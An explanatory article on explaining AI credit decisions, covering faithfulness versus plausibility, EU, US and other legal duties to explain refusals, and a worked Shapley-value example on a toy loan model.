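# Explaining AI decisions with feature importance, rules and counterfactuals, and measuring the explanations

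## What it means to explain a decision made by AI

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for showing people why an AI system produced a particular output, such as a diagnosis, a ranking of job applicants or a forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend. Work on explaining single decisions often takes its examples from consumer credit, where a lender enters facts about an applicant into a model and uses the result to grant or refuse a loan. Credit is a useful example because a refusal can do serious harm, the inputs have names that anyone can understand, and lenders in some countries must legally give reasons.

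*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the wish for explanations back to MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s with a large explanation component. The term XAI (explainable AI) came much later, from a project of DARPA, the US military's research agency. MYCIN ran on rules that people had written by hand, so explaining a diagnosis mostly meant listing the rules behind it. Most current models learn their calculations from data, so there is no author who could give the reason for a step.

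### Scores, thresholds and black boxes

A feature is one input to a model, such as income or the number of missed payments. From the features the model computes a score, for instance the probability that the applicant will default, meaning fail to repay. The lender compares the score with a threshold, the cut-off that turns a number into a yes or a no. (Companies often wrap further rules around the model, such as blacklists, as Martens and colleagues point out. If a blacklist settled the case, even a perfect explanation of the model tells the applicant nothing about her refusal.)

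A readable model is simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. The classic example is a scorecard, which gives points for each answer and adds them up. A black box is a model that nobody can follow by reading it, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Complex models are common. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, the most common type of model was gradient boosting, with 32% of all uses. Such a model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree is easy to read, but there can be several hundred of them, which is more than almost anyone can keep in mind at once.

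Secrecy has the same effect on a firm that buys its model from a supplier. When the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority repeated their survey in 2026, about 100 firms answered in full. Third parties provided 53% of the AI systems these firms considered most important, and only 24% of the firms said they deeply understood those third-party systems, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). The firms were rating their own understanding, so the true share may well be lower.

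The usual way to explain a black box is with a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. Martens and colleagues find it ironic that the way to explain software nobody can follow is to add more of it. The added software can also describe the model incorrectly.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one decision, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all cases. The two can easily differ. For example, missed payments may be the most influential feature across a bank's whole customer base but play no part in the refusal of someone who has never missed one. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, assigns global explanations mainly to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones to customers.

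The same paper defines "interpretability" as how far a person can understand a model's inner workings, and "explainability" as how far a person can get reasons for its output. The US standards agency NIST roughly reverses these definitions, and many researchers treat the two words as synonyms.

### A refused loan

A very small model is enough to show most of the difficulties. A lender knows four things about each applicant, and each is a yes or a no:

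- H: a short credit history
- U: high use of the credit limit
- D: missed payments (D for delinquency)
- Q: many recent credit inquiries, the traces left by applications for credit

The model computes the log-odds of default as follows, where a letter counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no:

log-odds = −6 + 4 × (H and U both present) + 3 × D + 2.5 × Q

Log-odds are another way of writing a probability. Here, they are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of repayment. Zero means that default and repayment are equally likely, and a higher number means that default is more likely. The lender refuses everyone whose log-odds are above zero.

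| What applies to the applicant | Log-odds | Probability of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −6 | 0.002 | Loan |
| H alone, or U alone | −6 | 0.002 | Loan |
| H and U | −2 | 0.12 | Loan |
| D and Q | −0.5 | 0.38 | Loan |
| H, U, D and Q | 3.5 | 0.97 | Refusal |

The applicant who wants to know why is in the last row. Her sum is −6 + 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 3.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.97.

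The increments 4, 3 and 2.5 come from *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), which uses them to show that two defensible ways of picking the main reasons for a refusal can pick different reasons. The constant of −6 and the threshold of 0 are not from the paper. They simplify the arithmetic but are unrealistic, since a real lender would refuse applicants whose chance of default was well below 38%.

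The 4 is added only when a short history and high use of the limit occur together. The formula doesn't determine how much of the 4 belongs to each, even though anybody can read all of it. Opening the black box would therefore not end the argument about what explains a decision, because the argument is partly about what "explain" means.

The example's four yes/no features allow only sixteen different applicants, so a reader can check any claim about this model by hand. That would be impractical with thirty such features, which would allow more than a billion different applicants.

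### Three questions about the refusal

Feature importance, also called attribution, gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to the output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an example from insurance supervision, in which a customer learns that driving history had a 40% influence on her premium, the type of vehicle 30% and location 20%. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 81% of the firms already using AI had some method of explanation. Feature importance was the most common, at 72%, followed at 64% by Shapley values, a version of feature importance that considers every combination of features.

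An explanation can state the rule behind a decision, such as "the lender refuses anyone who meets conditions A and B". A rule applies to other people in a way that a list of feature contributions does not, since the next applicant who meets the same conditions should get the same decision. The rule may come directly from a readable model or from a simple model trained to imitate a black box.

A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have produced a different decision. For example, a lender might tell a rejected applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have approved the loan if they earned £45,000.

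Feature importance, rules and counterfactuals explain different things about a decision, so the choice between them is more than a matter of taste. For the applicant with all four features, the features that contribute most to the decision are different from those in the smallest change that would alter it, even though both are calculated correctly.

All three techniques describe only the model. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", and the techniques answer only the first question. The loan model here is invented, but a real one would add 2.5 for recent inquiries because inquiries were correlated with default in past data. No explanation of the model can establish whether applying for credit makes anyone less able to repay.

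### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that her income was too low, even though the model has no income feature. That reason would be false, but she would probably believe it, since low income is a sensible reason for refusing a loan.

To describe this case, researchers distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model does, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the standard statement of this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, where they complained that many researchers conflated the two. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, "Your short credit history counted against you only because you also use most of your limit" is exactly true of the loan model, but many applicants would find it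 odd.

A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An obviously bad explanation would at least put the judge on guard, but a convincing one can lead the judge to trust the forecast more than is justified.

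Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. Asking people to rate explanations therefore measures plausibility, even if the questionnaire calls it something else.

They also reject improved human decisions as evidence that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. A system could highlight words in a text as the supposed grounds for its answer, but choose random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting has no connection with how the model reached any answer. This example is invented and extreme, but the same reasoning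 applies to milder cases. Better decisions show that the explanations are useful, but faithfulness has to be tested separately.

Researchers disagree about how much plausibility should count. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats it as a second desirable property, alongside faithfulness. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as being convincing whether or not the model is right or the explanation faithful, and they call pursuing it an ethical issue. Their concern seems the stronger position when someone gains from being believed, as a lender does when defending a refusal. It applies even more to systems that write their own explanations in fluent prose. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes language models' tendency to give self-explanations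 that are more convincing than informative to the way the models are trained.

Clarity still matters, because an applicant gains nothing from a faithful explanation they cannot understand. But a lender can fix that problem by rewriting the explanation, while rewriting the letter about income would not make it true.

### Who wants an explanation

*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) lists developers, who want to debug or improve the model; decision-makers, who need to know how far to trust it; and the people it affects, who may want to contest a decision or learn how to get a better one. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, also includes regulators, who audit a system for fairness, safety and legal compliance.

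In the loan example, these people would ask for different things. The refused applicant wants to know whether the lender had her data right and what she could do to get the loan. The loan officer, who may have the power to overrule the model, wants to know whether the model tends to go wrong in cases like this. The developer would like to see that H and U count only in combination, which might be a real pattern or an accident of the training data. The supervisor cares less about this applicant than about all applicants, and wants to know whether the reasons in the lender's letters match the model the lender runs.

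An explanation that helps one person can be useless to another. Martens and colleagues describe a loan applicant who receives a list of the hundred most important features, when she needed to know that another $200 of income would have got her the loan. A developer might find that list useful. People's interests can also conflict. Telling an applicant that she needed an income above $3,000 helps her, but it reveals a cut-off that the bank wants to keep private. Several true explanations usually exist for one decision, so whoever explains it can choose among them. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman to earn more and borrow less, but doesn't tell her that the model would have accepted her if she had been a man.

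The list of audiences is only a rough guide. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews in which people did not fit neatly into such groups, and *Information That Matters* (2024) adds that what people want from an explanation can depend on their role, their knowledge of AI and their knowledge of the subject. For example, a refused applicant who works in a bank may well ask the same questions as a developer.

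### Explanation as a measured property

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, so someone has to test it, and that requires a definite claim to test. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest treating the explanation itself as the claim and trying to disprove it. For example, if a method marks certain inputs as the important ones, a tester can remove them and check whether the decision changes. Faithfulness is a measured property in the sense that a stated test can show the explanation's claim about the model to be false.

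It is often hard to tell what an explanation means. Shanklin and colleagues observe that a list of important features could mean that the decision depended on those features or that those features were enough to produce it. Different tests are based on different readings, which is one reason they can give opposite results for the same explanation. In November 2026, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still described faithfulness as an open validation problem.

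In the loan model, the sentence "Missed payments were a main reason for the refusal" can be true or false depending on how it is read. A statistician might understand it to mean that missed payments raised the score a good deal. The applicant is more likely to understand that she would have had her loan without them. Changing D from yes to no, and leaving everything else the same, tests both readings. The log-odds fall from 3.5 to 0.5, so the sentence is true as the statistician reads it. It is false as the applicant reads it, because 0.5 is still above the threshold and the lender would still have refused her.

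## Finding out what the law requires you to explain

Where a refused loan applicant lives determines whether it is enough for the lender to write that missed payments were "a main reason". A compliance officer who approves refusal letters needs to know, for each law, who must give the explanation, who is entitled to it, when it is due and how detailed it must be. More than one law can apply to the same refusal, and several of the relevant dates fall between August 2026 and December 2027.

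### Fully automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The recitals (introductory paragraphs that guide how an EU law is interpreted) give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant have a human intervene, give her own view and contest the decision.

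Under Article 15(1)(h), if the applicant asks, the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's data) must tell her whether it makes such decisions about her and give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", normally within a month. Articles 13 and 14 require the same kind of information earlier, around the time the controller obtains the data. So the compliance officer needs two texts, a general one for the privacy notice and an individual one for the applicant who asks.

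Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply if a loan officer really makes the decision and treats the score as one consideration among several. The applicant's claim to an explanation is then uncertain, because Article 15 guarantees the information "at least" for decisions under Article 22 and does not specify whether it covers others.

In December 2023, the EU's highest court held that computing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Companies therefore can't avoid the rules on automated decisions simply by having one firm compute the score and another refuse the customer. The case (C-634/21) was about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, which disclosed the score and the broad outline of its method but kept the weights secret.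 After this ruling, a scoring company can owe an explanation to someone who has never been its customer.

### The ten-euro phone contract

The main authority on what the explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria that rated her as not creditworthy enough.

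CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It had sent her information including a score and a statement that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found this insufficient. The ruling became final, but the company sent nothing more, and the City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, refused to enforce it, saying the company had already done enough.

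CK then sued for enforcement in the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to work out exactly what the company must hand over. It appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data about CK that went into the calculation
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

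The expert also wanted CK to be able to check all this, so the company would have to supply a list of scores from the six months before and the six months after hers, all computed by the same rule.

There was good reason to check the company's information, because it showed that CK had very good credit standing, while the profiling behind the refusal had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the information did not match the facts. If so, the company had described a different calculation from the one that led to CK being refused a phone contract.

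### What a sufficient explanation contains

The Vienna court referred its questions to the Court of Justice, which first considered the word "meaningful". The meaning of this word varies between language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese words mean "useful", the Romanian one means "relevant", and the English and German ones can mean either that the information is intelligible or that it has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them.

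The Court then reasoned that people need the information mainly so that they can give their view and contest the decision under Article 22, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons. It concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. Legal scholars had argued for years about whether the GDPR contains such a right, because the regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in a recital.

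Under the judgment, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the applicant's data, however complex the calculation is. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and it must let her understand which of her data the company used. A complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because she would not find either concise and intelligible.

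For the refused applicant in the loan example, this probably means that the lender cannot just send her the line of arithmetic that adds 4, 3 and 2.5, even though it is short. Most people do not know what log-odds are. But the Court objected to the *mere* communication of a formula, so a lender can include one alongside something readable. (A supervisor or an applicant's lawyer might well want it.)

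The Court also suggested that, in credit profiling, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation. A loan applicant would learn, for example, that using less of her credit limit would have got her the loan. This is only an example of what a national court may accept, and the Court did not say which data to vary or by how much.

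The phrase "actually applied" comes close to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful. If Dun & Bradstreet's real profile of CK differed from the result it had reported to her, the company has to explain the difference, and she can also claim access to the real profile. But she has few ways to check what she receives. She can verify that her own data are correct, but the Court did not adopt the expert's list, and it left an authority or a court to decide whether to disclose other people's data. A plausible but false explanation would probably go undetected unless the authority or court investigated it.

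### Trade secrets

Companies often have a legitimate reason to keep a scoring method secret, since competitors could copy it and applicants could try to game it. Under the GDPR's recitals, the right of access should not harm trade secrets, but protecting them must not lead a company to withhold all information.

The Court of Justice requires a company that considers part of the explanation secret to give that material to the competent data protection authority or court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides whether the applicant may see all, part or none of it. The same procedure applies when the explanation would reveal other people's personal data.

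Austrian law normally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot decide the result in advance.

A bank that buys its model cannot show an authority a formula that the supplier refuses to reveal, so the compliance officer should check that the purchase contract requires the supplier to cooperate.

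### The new duty on consumer lenders in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive, fills much of the gap that the word "solely" leaves in the GDPR. Its Article 18(8) applies whenever a consumer's creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", so a lender cannot avoid it by having a loan officer approve the result.

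The consumer can request a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. She can also give her view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. According to a recital in the text from the Council of the European Union (2023), the explanation should include "the main variables", and a review need not end in a loan.

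The lender has to give the explanation only if the consumer asks for it, and Article 18 sets no deadline for doing so. Separately, Article 18(9) requires the lender to tell a rejected consumer without delay that it has rejected her application and, where this applies, that the assessment is based on automated processing. The lender must also tell her about her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision.

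Article 18 restricts how the lender assesses the consumer, as well as what the letter must explain. The lender must assess income, expenses and other financial circumstances, may not use data from social networks, and may not base the assessment exclusively on credit history. All four features of the loan model in the example are credit history. If a lender used this model alone to assess a consumer in the EU, a faithful explanation would reveal that the lender had broken the law, so the lender would have an obvious motive to be vague.

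A directive takes effect through national laws. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 48* (2023) required member states to publish theirs by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. Malta's consumer authority (MCCAA) also gives 20 November 2026 as the date the 2008 rules are replaced, in *Distance Marketing of Financial Services Directive (EU) 2023/2673*, a page on several consumer directives. Austria implements Directive 2023/2225 with its Verbraucherkreditgesetz 2026, according to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), a press release from the Austrian retail association (Handelsverband).

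The newspaper Qué! reported in *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) that Spain had not passed its reform by the date. In general, consumers cannot enforce a directive against a private lender until their country has made it national law. So for now, a refused applicant in Madrid has to rely on the GDPR and existing Spanish law, while one in Vienna can also use the new right.

### What the AI Act adds

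The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by risk, and its Annex III lists evaluating people's creditworthiness among the high-risk uses. Articles 13 and 14 set requirements for the provider, the company that develops the system, but give the loan applicant nothing directly. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer (here the lender) to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that include, where applicable, information relevant to explaining that output. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it.

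Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can ask for an explanation if a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision significantly affects her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain clearly and meaningfully the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. These elements could include a blacklist unrelated to the model.

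The EU changed the dates just before the duties were due to start. The amending Regulation 2026/1744 was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, by the law firm Cooley. For the systems in Annex III, the new Article 113 moves the start date of Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, to 2 December 2027. This includes Articles 13 and 14, in Section 2. The general date for the Act had been 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

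The new Article 113 does not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so going by the text, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. Its practical effect before December 2027 is doubtful, though, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes the systems in Annex III high-risk is in Article 6, part of the postponed Section 1. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. An applicant could answer that the legislators listed exactly what they wanted to postpone and left Article 86 out.

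For models already in use, the lender seems to have the better argument. Under the amended Article 111, companies whose high-risk systems were on the market or in service before the postponed date are subject to the Act only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. A separate rule covers systems that public authorities use. A bank that keeps its credit model unchanged may therefore have no obligations under Article 86, even in 2028.

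Article 86(3) narrows the right further by limiting it to cases where other EU law does not already provide it. In consumer credit, the GDPR covers decisions without human involvement, and the new directive covers assessments that are partly automated. Article 86 therefore matters mostly for loans outside the directive, such as mortgages and business loans to self-employed people, when a loan officer makes the final decision. A compliance officer at a consumer lender can reasonably put the GDPR and the directive first.

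### Principal reasons in the United States

US lenders must give reasons for refusing credit whether a person or a model made the decision, and this duty is older than the widespread use of machine learning in credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, and section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse action notice. For a consumer, the lender must generally send the notice within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice either gives the specific reasons or tells the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. If she asks, the lender has 30 days to answer.

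The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A statement that the applicant failed to reach the required score, or did not meet the lender's internal standards, is insufficient. The official comments on the regulation add several details:

- The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.
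- More than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her.

The false letter about the applicant's income would violate the accuracy requirement. The comments also explicitly favour faithfulness over plausibility. If the age of the applicant's car was a reason for the decision, the lender must disclose it even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

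But the last detail makes the US notice much thinner than an explanation under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The lender may write "length of credit history" and stop there. It need not reveal that a short history counts only when the applicant also uses most of her credit limit, although that is the most useful fact about the model. With four features, it could even name all four and stay within the suggested number. (The comments describe ways of selecting the principal reasons from a score, but prescribe none of them.)

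The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these requirements to AI in circulars published in 2022 and 2023. It took the position that a lender cannot excuse vague reasons by citing the complexity of its model, and that ticking the nearest reason on the official sample form is not enough if that reason is inaccurate. The Bureau withdrew the circulars in May 2025, but this left section 1002.9 and the official comments unchanged. The Bureau's April 2026 rule came from a proposal to change Regulation B's provisions on discrimination and special credit programmes, and the proposal did not cover the notice.

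### Colorado's law of 2026

Individual US states can add duties. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas including lending, employment, housing and insurance. It covers technology whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, so the duty can apply even when a human makes the decision.

A company must give notice before it uses such technology, and a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must send the consumer a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it. It must also tell her how to get more information, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. She can correct wrong data, but not a score or a prediction. She can also ask for a human review,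 which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Under the act, the reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, must consider the relevant evidence and must not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output. The applicant has no equivalent right to learn those factors. Colorado's 2024 AI law, which the 2026 act replaces, would have required companies to tell her the principal reasons for the decision.

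The loss is small in lending because Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons anyway. A federal notice also counts as the Colorado notice if it contains everything Colorado requires, so a lender will probably add a few sentences to its existing letter to explain the model's role and the right to a review.

Companies may withhold trade secrets if they tell the consumer they have done so. Unlike *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the act does not require them to submit the secret to an authority or court that decides what the consumer may see. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the violation, and the act creates no new right for consumers to sue. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, the day the main duties begin. Until the rules are final, lenders cannot be sure how much they must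 disclose about a model's role.

### California, South Korea and China

California's privacy agency issued the state's rules on automated decisions, which bind companies from 1 January 2027. A consumer can ask a company to explain the technology's logic and how it led to the outcome in her case. The rules matter less to banks than to employers or landlords, because the state's privacy act exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law.

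Since March 2024, Article 37-2 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has given people the right to request and receive an explanation of a fully automated decision. They can also generally refuse such a decision if it seriously affects their rights or duties. As under the GDPR, these rights do not apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement.

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets a person demand an explanation when an automated decision has a major effect on her interests. It is broader in one respect, because the word "solely" restricts only her right to refuse the decision, not her right to an explanation.

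### What the laws leave to the lender

None of these laws requires a company to use a particular technique or sets a numerical standard for the explanation's accuracy. The Court of Justice's hint about varying the data comes closest to naming a technique, but lenders don't have to follow it. The numbers in the laws are mostly deadlines, along with the US suggestion to give no more than four reasons.

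A lender could therefore comply or fail to comply with any of the three: feature importance, a rule or a counterfactual. It must not describe a calculation it did not perform, because the EU judgment requires the procedure "actually applied" and the US comments require the factors actually scored. Neither gives a test for whether an explanation matches the calculation.

The table sets out the duties for a refused loan.

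| Law | Who owes it to whom | When | What the explanation contains | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Lender or scoring company to the applicant, at least if the decision was solely automated | On request, normally within a month | Procedure and principles actually applied, and which data the company used | Since May 2018 |
| Directive 2023/2225, Article 18(8) | Lender to the consumer, even if a human took part | On request | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | From 20 November 2026, through national law |
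| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Provider to the lender | With the system | Information and tools for interpreting and overseeing the output | From 2 December 2027 for credit |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Lender to the applicant, if other EU law gives her no such right | On request | Role of the AI system and main elements of the decision | Since 2 August 2026 on the text, with doubtful effect before December 2027 |
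| Regulation B, section 1002.9 | US lender to the applicant | Notice generally within 30 days of a completed application | Specific principal reasons, in the notice or on request | In force |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Lender to the consumer | Within 30 days of the decision | Role of the technology, with details of the system and data on request | Decisions from 1 January 2027 |

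## Computing how much each feature mattered

A lender that has to name the principal reasons for a refusal must first rank the features. The obvious method, removing the refused applicant's problems one at a time, fails on the loan model. Her log-odds fall by 4 without the short history (H), by 4 without the high use of her credit limit (U), by 3 without the missed payments (D) and by 2.5 without the recent inquiries (Q). Her log-odds of 3.5 are only 9.5 above the −6 of someone with no problems, but these effects add up to 13.5 because the joint effect of H and U is counted twice.

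Starting from someone with no problems and adding each problem on its own leads to the opposite mistake. Neither H nor U changes anything alone, so the effects add up to only 5.5, which leaves out the joint effect of H and U.

### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value avoids both mistakes by adding the problems one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the effect of each. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation among the participants. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), Chen, Covert and colleagues explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Each employee's share is the profit she adds when she joins the colleagues already there, averaged over every possible order of arrival.

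For a model, the features take the place of the employees. The analyst starts from a reference profile, the comparison case from which contributions are counted, and switches the features one by one to the applicant's values. Here the reference is an applicant with none of the four problems. This is what happens in the order H, U, D, Q:

| Step | Log-odds | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Reference profile | −6 | |
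| Switch H | −6 | 0 |
| Switch U | −2 | +4 |
| Switch D | 1 | +3 |
| Switch Q | 3.5 | +2.5 |

U gets the whole joint effect in this order because H came before it. When U comes before H, H gets it instead. Each comes before the other in 12 of the 24 possible orders, so on average they get 2 each. D always adds 3 and Q always adds 2.5. The Shapley values of U, H, D and Q are therefore 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, which add up to 9.5.

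The general formula for feature i is:

φ(i) = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S is any set of features without i, and |S| is its size. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and all others are absent, which here means they have the reference's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For H, the difference in the last bracket is 4 if S contains U and 0 otherwise. The sets {U}, {U, D} and {U, Q} each have a weight of 1/12, and {U, D, Q} has a weight of 1/4. These weights add to 1/2, so the result for H is half of 4, which is 2.

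Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out Shapley's proof that no other way of dividing the total has all of these properties:

- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the whole difference.
- Symmetry: interchangeable features get the same amount.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes anything gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two models, the contributions are sums too.

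The loan model shows how the proof works. Linearity lets the analyst treat the three terms of the formula separately. D and Q never affect the term worth 4, so they get none of it. H and U must share all of it, and symmetry requires them to share it equally.

The equal split is a convention about fairness, and the proof applies only after someone has defined v(S). Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list many ways to define it and conclude that this variety makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". That is a little harsh, because the result still rules out other ways of dividing the total once v is fixed, but calling a number *the* Shapley value is not enough to justify it.

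### The reference profile

Suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone who also uses most of his credit limit but has no other problem. This person's log-odds are also −6, so the gap to explain is still 9.5. U gets 0 because it is the same for both people, and H gets the full 4. D and Q keep their 3 and 2.5. H moves from joint last to first, although the model and the applicant are the same.

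Sarpong and Commey find the same effect in a minimal model that multiplies two inputs. They regard both sets of numbers as valid answers to different questions. In the loan example, the questions are why the applicant scored worse than someone with a clean record and why she scored worse than another heavy borrower.

Software often uses zero as the reference value for every feature, which can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model with a feature for gender. Being male contributes nothing to a man's result if men are coded as 0, but contributes −10 if men are coded as 1, even though the two models make identical predictions.

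An analyst can also average over many references, such as a sample of past applicants. Suppose half of them have a short history and, independently, half use most of their limit. H gets 2 compared with people who have neither problem, 4 compared with those who have only U, and 0 compared with the half who have a short history, so its average is 1.5. The choice of sample still matters, since comparing an older man only with other older men explains something different from comparing him with everyone.

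### The output being explained

The numbers so far explain the applicant's log-odds, but she wants to know why the lender refused her. The analyst can apply the same procedure to the decision by counting a loan as 0 and a refusal as 1. The model refuses people who have H, U and at least one of D and Q. In every order, exactly one feature turns the loan into a refusal. D does so only when H and U come before it and Q comes after it, which happens in 2 of the 24 orders. Q also does so in 2 orders, and H and U do so in 10 each.

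| Output explained | H | U | D | Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Probability of default | 0.264 | 0.264 | 0.244 | 0.196 | 0.968 |
| Decision | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1 |

All three rows use the same model, applicant and reference. A lender that names the two largest contributions would tell the applicant about her missed payments and inquiries if it explained the log-odds, but about her short history and high use of credit if it explained the decision.

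The decision is closer to what the applicant asked about, but it doesn't show how far she was above the threshold, which a developer would usually want to know. SHAP is the best-known software package for Shapley values. According to its documentation, the "raw" output for a yes/no model built with XGBoost (a popular gradient boosting tool) is the log-odds, but users can choose the probability instead.

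### Filling in absent features

With a single reference, an absent feature takes the reference's value. With a population as the reference, the analyst needs a rule for choosing values. The marginal rule draws them from everyone, whatever the applicant's other features are. The conditional rule draws them only from people who share the applicant's values on the features that are present. If the features are independent, both rules give the same result.

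The two rules give different results when features are correlated. Suppose half of the past applicants have both missed payments and many inquiries, the other half have neither, and this is unrelated to H and U. Under the marginal rule, D gets 1.5 and Q gets 1.25, half of their earlier values. Under the conditional rule, knowing whether an applicant has missed payments also means knowing whether they have many inquiries. Whichever feature comes first gets the credit for both, so each averages 1.375. H and U get 1.5 under either rule.

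The marginal rule requires the analyst to score people with missed payments and no inquiries, who don't exist in this population. A real black box's training data would include no such people, so its output for them may be arbitrary. The conditional rule can give credit to features that the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features, and the conditional rule gave non-zero contributions to the other seven as well.

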